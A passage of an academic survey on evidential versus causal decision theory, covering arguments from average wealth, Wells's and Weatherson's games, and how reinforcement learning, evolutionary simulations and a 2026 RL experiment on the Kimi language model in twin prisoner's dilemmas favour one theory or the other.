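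| | Games in which she heard "you will win" | Games in which she heard "you will lose" | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialist | 100, gaining $2 each | 900, losing $1 each | average loss of $0.70 |
| Causalist | 900, gaining $1 each | 100, losing $2 each | average gain of $0.70 |

The evidentialist is $1 ahead after either announcement but $1.40 behind overall, because she seldom hears good news. The roles are reversed in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers are ahead whatever the box holds but seldom find it full.

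The evidentialist can't explain away her worse results with the causalist's defence that the other agent had better opportunities, because the Yankees won 900 games for each bettor.

Ahmed and Price object that Arntzenius conflates Mary's points of view before and after she hears the announcement. As Wells reports their reply, before the announcement she expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse, but EDT recommends them only afterwards, when she expects them to do better. She is right to expect this, because among bettors who have heard the same thing, those who back the Red Sox always do $1 better. So EDT never recommends a bet that she expects, at that moment, to do worse.

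This account of EDT's advice is correct, and it sorts bettors by their evidence, as Gallow's Erica would. But someone who watched the two bettors for a season would see the causalist get steadily richer. Schwarz asks why that isn't "overwhelming empirical evidence" against EDT, if the one-boxers' millions are supposed to be such evidence against CDT.

The example also has a weakness in its treatment of the causalist. In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that she has no beliefs about which bet she will place. Wells shows that a causalist who knows how she makes decisions can't always bet on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she knows that the Yankees will win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox, so her probability that the Yankees will win must equal her probability of betting against them. CDT favours betting on the Yankees only if they have more than a 2/3 chance of winning,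 so she should bet on them only while she is at least 2/3 sure that she won't. The traveller who had to choose between Aleppo and Damascus has the same problem.

Wells tries to repair the example by letting each bettor pay a small fee, before the series starts, to silence the predictor. The evidentialist pays because otherwise she would bet on the Red Sox all season. The causalist also pays, because she can't be sure she would bet on the Yankees after bad news. Both then bet on the Yankees every time and end up equally rich.

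### A fair coin and a light

Wells therefore designed a game in which a causalist who knows her own mind never wavers. He calls it Newcomb Coin Toss. As in his simpler game Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the player can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. After the coin has landed, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box, and then sets a light:

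| | The predictor expected her to buy | The predictor expected her to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains the check | on or off, by coin toss | on |
| The box contains the invoice | off | on or off, by coin toss |

Before deciding about the box, the player can either look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

It seems absurd to pay $3,000 for a box one can have for free, but EDT recommends it to anyone who has looked at the light. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the player buys, the predictor expected her to, and the light can then be on only if the box contains the check. So buying means a certain gain of $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that instead. The light is then always on with a check and half the time with an invoice, so the chance of a check is 2/3, and the expected gain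 is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667. The same reasoning gives the figures for a light that is off:

| Evidential value of | Light on | Light off | Before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Taking it for free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

Wells calculates that with a 99% reliable predictor, buying still comes out ahead by about $200 in each case. Buying looks better once the player has seen the light, whether it is on or off, but much worse beforehand. The light is on only a quarter of the time for players who buy, but three-quarters of the time for players who take the box for free.

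An evidentialist who knows all this would like to take the box for free, but she also knows that she will waste $3,000 buying it if she looks at the light. Looking is therefore worth −$2,000 to her. If she pays the $2,000 fee, she will take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so she pays it.

A causalist never buys, because her choice has no effect on what is in the box. Buying leaves her $3,000 poorer whether the light is on or off, whatever she believes about her own choice. So she looks at the light and takes the box without paying the fee.

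| | Check | Invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialist | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Causalist | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

The evidentialist is $2,000 behind in each column, so this time the same-state comparison agrees with the pooled one. The coin landed before the predictor did anything, and over many months both players get about the same number of checks. The evidentialist also can't object, as Ahmed and Price did about the baseball bets, that the comparison combines what she expects at one time with what EDT advises at another. She pays the fee before she sees the light, and at that moment she expects to do worse than a causalist.

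Wells concludes that the evidentialist has reason to envy the causalist's decisions, whereas the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has reason to envy only the one-boxer's opportunities. He gives causalists their own taunt, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" He doesn't claim to refute Lewis's proof that EDT can't face a predictor who richly rewards whatever EDT counts as irrational, since no single choice in this game carries such a reward.

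Arntzenius gives an argument against paying the fee that doesn't depend on the money lost. If a friend with the same beliefs and desires as you learns something that she may not tell you, but she may still advise you, surely you should take her advice. Your future self is such a friend if the only change in her is that she has learned more. Mary violates this principle, and the player who pays not to see the light spends money to violate it.

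### Binding oneself in advance

The evidentialist would earn as much as the causalist if she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free. Making that commitment would be rational according to EDT, so one might blame her loss on her inability to commit rather than on EDT.

Wells grants that EDT does no worse in a version with binding, where the player writes both decisions on a card, hands it to a proxy, and watches from a soundproof glass cell as the proxy carries them out. In the original game, she has to make the second decision herself, and she has strong evidence that she will then do whatever she considers rational. Wells holds that a plan is an option for an agent only if she is certain to carry it out if she tries. By that standard, "look, then take the box for free" isn't an option for the evidentialist.

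Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had turned the excuse into a general principle in 2004. They argued that if a rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. They were defending standard decision theory against cases of this kind. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

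Wells rejects it too. In this case, he argues, the causalist can't bind herself either, yet she does better, so their shared inability can't explain the difference between them. He finds a weaker principle more plausible: if *no* theory can avoid some bad result without binding, the result shouldn't count against any particular theory. That doesn't help EDT, because CDT avoids the loss without binding.

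This seems a good answer to the evidentialist, but causalists should be careful with it. In Parfit's desert, followers of FDT pay the driver without having bound themselves to pay, and they usually survive. So the weaker principle doesn't excuse CDT when its followers die there. A causalist would have to say instead that those who pay were lucky to be rescued, as she says one-boxers were lucky to find the box full.

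### Do the players face the same problem?

Ahmed (2020) replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hasn't presented any one decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists despite equal opportunities. He says Wells's example can generate four different problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though they typically have better opportunities for money.

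His main complaint, as Weatherson summarizes it, is that the players don't have the same evidence when they decide about the fee. The evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT after looking at the light, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT. One can see what difference this makes by separating the players according to what they know and expect. With a perfect predictor, the expected results are:

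| | Evidentialist | Causalist |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding about the fee, expecting to buy after looking | pays, −$1,000 | pays, −$1,000 |
| Deciding about the fee, expecting to take the box for free after looking | looks, +$1,000 | looks, +$1,000 |
| Deciding about the box, light on | buys, +$3,000 | takes it for free, +$2,667 |
| Deciding about the box, light off | buys, −$3,667 | takes it for free, −$4,000 |

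The evidentialist never does worse than a causalist in the same row. In the last two rows she does better, but her boxes are also better. When the light is on, all the buyers have a check, compared with only two-thirds of the others. Here the causalist would be the one to explain a gap in wealth by unequal opportunities.

The trouble with this defence is that, among agents who understand themselves, no evidentialist belongs in the second row and no causalist in the first, because their different theories give them different expectations. If an evidentialist pays $2,000 because she foresees what EDT will tell her to do, the payment seems to be a cost of following EDT. Weatherson also pointed out that if such differences make a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their wealth.

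Ahmed also claims to have a case that works the other way, in which causalists have the same opportunities to make money as evidentialists but end up worse off. A causalist might lose money even when the amount to win is always the same, as in a version of the door game from Gallow's dialogue that costs $30 to play. The predictor puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to open. If it expects the player to stay out, it tosses a coin to choose the door.

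The predictor is 80% reliable, so an evidentialist expects only $20 from either door and stays out. A causalist's probabilities for the two doors add up to 1, so she values at least one door at $50 or more and pays to play. On average she loses $10 a round. Gallow's rule also advises playing, since by its measure staying out squanders $20 and playing squanders only $10. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* notes that if causalists voluntarily lose money to someone else in some problems, other people have a strong incentive to put them in those problems.

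The causalist may object that her opportunities were equal only in amount, because the money was usually behind the door she was about to leave shut. But someone who stayed out and kept her $30 did better than she did, with the same $100 on offer.

Two-stage games can also pose a problem for causalists. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a game from Ahmed's 2014 book in which the player faces a Newcomb problem and then has to bet on whether the prediction was accurate. She trusts the predictor, so she expects to bet that it was. But if she thinks the predictor expected her to take one box, she will also think that taking one box would win her the bet. CDT's recommendation at the first stage therefore seems to depend on what she thinks was predicted, which it never does in Newcomb's problem alone.

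### A payoff that neither theory consults

Weatherson (2024) wanted a game to which Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply. A fair coin lands where only the player can see it. She then says "Up" or "Down" aloud, and a demon, who hears her, guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to guess right. It is almost perfect at predicting her strategy, meaning what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. If it expects her to say the same word either way, or if what she says surprises it, it tosses a coin of its own to make its guess. The player's payoffs, in units of value, are:

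| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory tells her to say Up, and the demon knows this. So the only open question is what she should say after tails. Her expected payoffs then depend on what the demon thought she would say after tails:

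| After tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| She says Up | 34 | 40 |
| She says Down | 22 | 44 |

For example, if the demon expected Up and she says Up, it learns nothing and guesses at random, so she gets 34 on average, the mean of 40 and 28. If it expected Down and she says Up, it wrongly concludes that the coin landed heads, and she gets 40.

An evidentialist assumes that the demon has predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and says Down. For a causalist, the better word to say is whichever one the demon predicted, and causalists disagree about what to do in such cases. Gallow's rule favors the choice that would improve more on the alternative if the demon predicted it correctly. Up improves on Down by 34 − 22 = 12, and Down improves on Up by 44 − 40 = 4, so someone who follows the rule says Up.

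| | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follower of Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

Gallow's follower ends up three times as well off as the evidentialist, even though she does worse after tails, the only case in which they act differently. Her whole advantage comes after heads, when they both say Up. Because she always says Up, the demon can't learn anything from it, and half the time it guesses wrong and she gets 400. The evidentialist says Up only after heads, so the demon can tell from her answer how the coin landed.

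If the 400 becomes an unknown amount *x*, both players still say Up after heads as long as *x* is above zero. After tails, neither considers *x*, because they can no longer get it. The evidentialist averages 42 whatever *x* is, while Gallow's follower averages (40 + *x* + 40 + 28)/4 = (108 + *x*)/4. The two averages are equal when *x* is 60, and below that the argument from riches favours EDT. If *x* is 50, for instance, Gallow's follower averages only 39.5. So the size of one payoff decides which theory the argument supports, although that payoff is irrelevant under both theories at the point where they disagree.

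Weatherson thinks this happens because both theories are consequentialist in the sense that they judge a choice only by what can still come of it. The argument from riches depends instead on which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. He concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use this argument, because if foreseeably higher returns in Newcomb's problem refute CDT, then foreseeably higher returns in his own game refute EDT.

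He also thinks he has answered Ahmed. In this game, nobody's choice depends on what she expects to do later. When the coin has landed tails, followers of both theories believe they would have said Up after heads, and that the demon expected them to. They may disagree about whether the demon expected Up or Down after tails, but only in the way that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what is in the opaque box.

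An evidentialist can still try the reply that Ahmed and Price gave to Arntzenius. Players who have seen tails have different evidence from players who have seen heads, so the two groups should be compared separately. Among those who have seen tails, evidentialists are 10 ahead, and among those who have seen heads, everyone acts the same way. This reply is consistent, but it limits the argument from riches to what an agent can foresee when she chooses, given her evidence and her act. Schwarz's complaint was that an argument limited in this way has EDT as a premise. If evidentialists count everyone from the start of the game, the argument doesn't need that premise, but it counts against them.

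Weatherson's result doesn't vindicate causalists. Gallow's followers are still poorer than evidentialists in Newcomb's problem, and Weatherson says he isn't arguing against EDT. His point is that a theory's better average in one problem means little if the other theory has the better average in another. Some causalists also don't beat EDT in his game. By his account, Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would follow EDT and say Down after tails. Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either word, and for Joyce the choice depends on how likely the player, when she began deliberating, thought she was to say Up.

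Weatherson also doesn't aim his argument at people who aren't consequentialists in his sense, such as Levinstein and Soares. Someone who scores whole policies takes *x* into account by comparing 42 with (108 + *x*)/4 before the coin lands. She then always says Up if *x* is above 60, and says Down after tails if it is below. She can still appeal to average wealth in Weatherson's game. He thinks there are separate arguments against such theories, especially from cases in which a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake, like the one who left a note beside a bomb.

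### Two foolish professors

The average results in Elga's play favour EDT in both scenes. People who leave Causey's outlets alone avoid the shocks he gets. Evidentia uses a stun gun on visitors, and those she shocks have almost always avoided the twenty shocks of the week before. Most people would still want to take the stun gun away from her, however well her visitors do on average.

Evidentia's visitor, Neutra, has a good argument against the shock. Both want Neutra to get as few shocks as possible, and Neutra knows everything relevant that Evidentia knows. Neutra also remembers whether she got any shocks last week, and she would rather not have one now. She is in effect the better-informed friend in Arntzenius's argument. Evidentia is unmoved, and when Neutra tries to tell her what happened, she puts her fingers in her ears. If Evidentia heard the answer, she would see no point in the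 shock, and that would be evidence that Neutra had already suffered twenty.

Then an administrator announces that the device scanned the wrong person. It predicted whether Neutra would shock Evidentia, so now Neutra has to decide whether to shock her. Evidentia agrees that a rational and kind person in Neutra's place would pull the trigger. But she remembers last week and hopes that Neutra will be irrational or unkind.

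At the end, Neutra tells both professors that they are bonkers, and they ask her which decision rule implies that both of them acted irrationally. FDT doesn't, at least if the devices work by modelling how people decide, since it would recommend that Causey stop and Evidentia carry on. Elga doesn't think that Neutra should look for such a rule. He thinks that anyone who defends CDT or EDT should explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting. An evidentialist, for example, can say that we see the second scene from the perspective of Neutra, who knows what happened last week, and forget that Evidentia doesn't.

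## What learning and selection do with records of success

People can disagree about what the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers show, but in some systems such results directly determine what agents do next. A learning program repeats the acts that have brought it the most reward, and in an evolving population the agents with the highest scores leave the most copies. Whether such a process produces one-boxers or two-boxers can depend on whose results it compares.

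### A learner that averages its own payoffs

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by rewarding its acts, so that it comes to favour acts that earn more. The usual theory assumes that the reward for an act doesn't depend on how likely the program was to choose it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the reward for an act and the situation it leads to can both depend on the program's policy, here meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

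One of their examples is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, and careful driving gets better results because it prevents accidents. But if thousands of these cars always drove carefully, other drivers would learn to cut them off, and the results of the trial would no longer apply.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee its individual acts. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 points with probability p. The transparent box always holds 5 points.

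| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The learner keeps an estimate Q of what each act pays. After each round it updates the estimate for the act it has just taken:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1/n the nth time the learner takes an act, Q is the plain average of everything that act has paid. The learner usually takes the act with the higher Q and occasionally tries the other one.

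If p stays at 0.5 for a while, the estimates approach 5 for one box and 10 for both, so the learner starts taking both boxes more often. Its payoffs then fall, but two-boxing still yields 5 points more than one-boxing at every value of p. A learner that settles on two-boxing gets 5 points a round, half of what a steady one-boxer gets.

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, which is one where every act the learner takes has the highest expected payoff given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner never stops trying every act, eventually chooses the act with the best estimate almost every time, and has accurate estimates once its policy has settled. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting can also settle on taking one box, because it may never find out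 what taking both would pay.

The learner in effect applies Chloe's first test from Gallow's dialogue, because its experiments show whether another act would earn more under its current policy. The predictor can't foresee these experiments, so they resemble the coin tosses in Greene's first experiment.

The same learner would take one box if a reliable predictor could foresee each act, since its record would then show a higher average for one-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. So averaging one's own payoffs gives a causalist's answer when the learner's experiments are unpredictable and an evidentialist's when they are predictable.

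### Learners that never settle

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle at all. Suppose a learner has been taking one box for a long time, except for experiments in 1% of rounds. The opaque box is then full 99% of the time, so one-boxing averages 9.9. When the learner first tries both boxes, it gets 15. Two-boxing now has the better average, so the learner switches, and the predictor responds by almost always leaving the opaque box empty. The next two rounds pay 5 each, which lowers the average for two-boxing to 10 and then to 8.3. The learner goes back to one box until another experiment pays 15.

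If this continues, the learner takes one box in about 98% of rounds. About half of its two-boxing rounds are experiments that paid 15, and the rest paid 5, so both acts average about 10 in its record. But under either policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. This is Simpson's paradox within a single learner's history. The average for each act mixes rounds when the predictor expected one-boxing with rounds when it expected two-boxing. The averages come to compare the acts under one policy only if the learner stops switching policies.

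In other problems the learner can't settle because of the kind of policy it uses. In Bell and colleagues' version of the choice between Aleppo and Damascus, as in the door game, whichever option the player leans towards looks worse. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the better estimate never gives the two cities equal chances.

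A learner that shifts its probabilities more gradually can do better. In one variant, going to Aleppo pays 5 even if Death is there, and the ratifiable policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Simulated learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their experimenting slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem in which even gradual learners almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose all three acts equally often, and a learner that comes close to it tends to move away.

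### Scoring whole policies instead

A learner could instead record how much each *policy* earned. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners usually come to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected value among those they consider. In Newcomb's problem, this means comparing the 10 points a steady one-boxer gets with the 5 a steady two-boxer gets.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores policies using *infra-Bayesianism*, an approach for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. Where the agent has no basis for a probability, it scores a policy by its worst expected payoff among the possibilities left open.

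In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is r, the average payoff of a policy that takes one box with probability p is

10 × [p(2r − 1) + 1 − r] + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the average payoff by 20r − 11, so one-boxing is the better policy when the accuracy r is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average, compared with $2 for always taking both. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy on each side of that threshold.

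But the agent didn't learn to take one box from anyone's results. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say there was nothing to learn in this setting. It took one box because it compared policies, as Wei Dai's proposal recommends. Its caution about worst cases made no difference, since it had no unknown probabilities to be cautious about, and it would have made the same choice using ordinary expected values.

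Bell and colleagues describe a game in which scoring policies has a clearer advantage. A player and an opponent with the same policy each choose a or b. They get 2 points each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. A learner that compares acts can settle on b, because choosing a while the opponent chooses b would earn nothing. Aryal and colleagues report that their approach finds the best policy in this game too.

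### Agents that inherit a decision procedure

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) simulates decision procedures competing for descendants. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents play the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 7 points each, and if both defect, they get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents follow FDT, a third always cooperate, and a third always defect, as CDT recommends in a single game.

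Each generation, the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, choosing high scorers more often, and removes 1%, choosing low scorers more often. A copy inherits its parent's decision procedure. The program also gives 0.1% of agents a new type at random.

Before each game, an agent receives a signal of its opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time. FDT's followers cooperate only when the signal says that the opponent also follows FDT. The average scores in the first generation are:

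| Opponent | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 9.85 | 10.00 |
| Follower of FDT | 6.70 | 4.30 |
| All three equally often | 6.80 | 6.10 |

Followers of FDT do slightly worse than followers of CDT against the first two kinds of opponent, because they sometimes mistake these opponents for followers of FDT and cooperate. Their whole lead comes from games against each other. Even in those games, each of them would score 3 points more by defecting, whatever the opponent did. They cooperate 90% of the time, which lowers their average score by 2.7 points. But they cooperate with followers of CDT only 5% of the time. An opponent's cooperation adds 6 points, so followers of FDT gain 5.1 points more from it than followers of CDT do, which leaves them ahead by 2.4. One-boxers' lead in Newcomb's problem has the same structure,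 with the full box corresponding to the opponent's cooperation.

The program makes a pooled comparison because it rewards agents for their whole score, including points they get because of how others treat their type. FDT therefore spreads only if its followers can recognise each other well enough. Suppose the signal is right with probability s, and an agent who reads "FDT" should assign probability q to the opponent following FDT. Cooperating loses an agent 3 points, and by FDT's reasoning it gains 6 with probability s × q, so FDT recommends cooperating only when s × q exceeds one half. In Topper's runs, followers of FDT always defected when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, and spread no faster than CDT. They eventually took over when the signal was right about 65% of the time.

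FDT also took over in a population that began with about 90% CDT followers, but only with the random changes of type. Without them, the shares stayed near nine to one. Those changes directly help a rare type because they turn more agents into it than out of it.

The simulation leaves out agents who look like followers of FDT but always defect. Such a mimic would average 9.4 against followers of FDT and 7.8 overall in the first generation, more than any agent in the table. If mimics could arise, followers of FDT might not keep their lead.

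Topper also had 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half following CDT, play Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes against a 99% accurate predictor. The prizes were 10,000 and 1,000. A follower of FDT averages 9,910 and a follower of CDT 1,100, and FDT quickly took over the population. The program counts everyone who plays, including those who never see the 10,000. Among those who do see it, followers of CDT score 1,000 more.

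These results come from simulations and some calculations of expected scores rather than from a general proof. Topper also left EDT out of the competition.

### Training Kimi against its own copies

In the 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts. Each prompt described a single prisoner's dilemma in which the other player was another copy of the model reading the same prompt. In one prompt, two stallholders choose whether to keep their prices up or slash them. If both players cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, the defector gains 2, or 10 in some prompts, and the cooperator loses 1.

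At each step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to a prompt and gave each one its average score against the other 15. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. With the smaller prize, in a group of eight cooperators and eight defectors, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, which is also the group's average, so the training doesn't reinforce cooperation.

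All 16 answers come from the same policy, so comparing them again compares acts under one policy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains the effect with a model that cooperates 90% of the time. Its copy will cooperate with that probability whatever the model does on this occasion, so defecting earns more. With the payoffs above, a defector averages 1.8 and a cooperator 0.8.

The training converged after 70 steps. The average score fell, which one commenter took as a sign that the training method was badly broken. The researchers replied that the trained model would do better than the original *against the same opponent*. Both points are correct, but they compare different things. The trained model scores lower because the copies it plays against have also learned to defect.

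The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On a benchmark with 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor.

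But defecting against a copy is sometimes consistent with EDT. An agent who knows exactly how likely she is to cooperate learns nothing about her copy from her own act, so defecting is the better choice under EDT. Even if she considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, cooperating raises the chance that her copy cooperates only from 1/3 to 2/3. With the smaller prize, cooperating is then worth 1/3 and defecting is worth 2/3. As one commenter suggests, Kimi's new opinions may partly reflect an association between CDT and defection in what people have written.

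The researchers say they have shown only that such an effect is possible. They used a very simple setting, designed to make the effect easy to observe, and don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

Other ways of training on the same game could favour cooperation. A reader of the Redwood Research blog points out that if the copies also shared their random choices, they would always act alike. Cooperating would earn 1 and defecting nothing, so training would no longer favour CDT. A commenter on the Kimi experiment imagines several models, each playing against its own copies, with the highest-earning models spreading at the expense of the others. This would favour models that cooperate, even though defectors still outscore cooperators within each model's group.

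One could reverse Topper's result in the same way, by letting agents reproduce according to how far they outscore others whose opponents made the same move. Defecting always earns 3 more in that comparison, so CDT would spread instead of FDT. A simulation can show what each rule for counting success produces, but the programmer has to choose the rule first, and the results can't show that it was the right rule for judging a choice.
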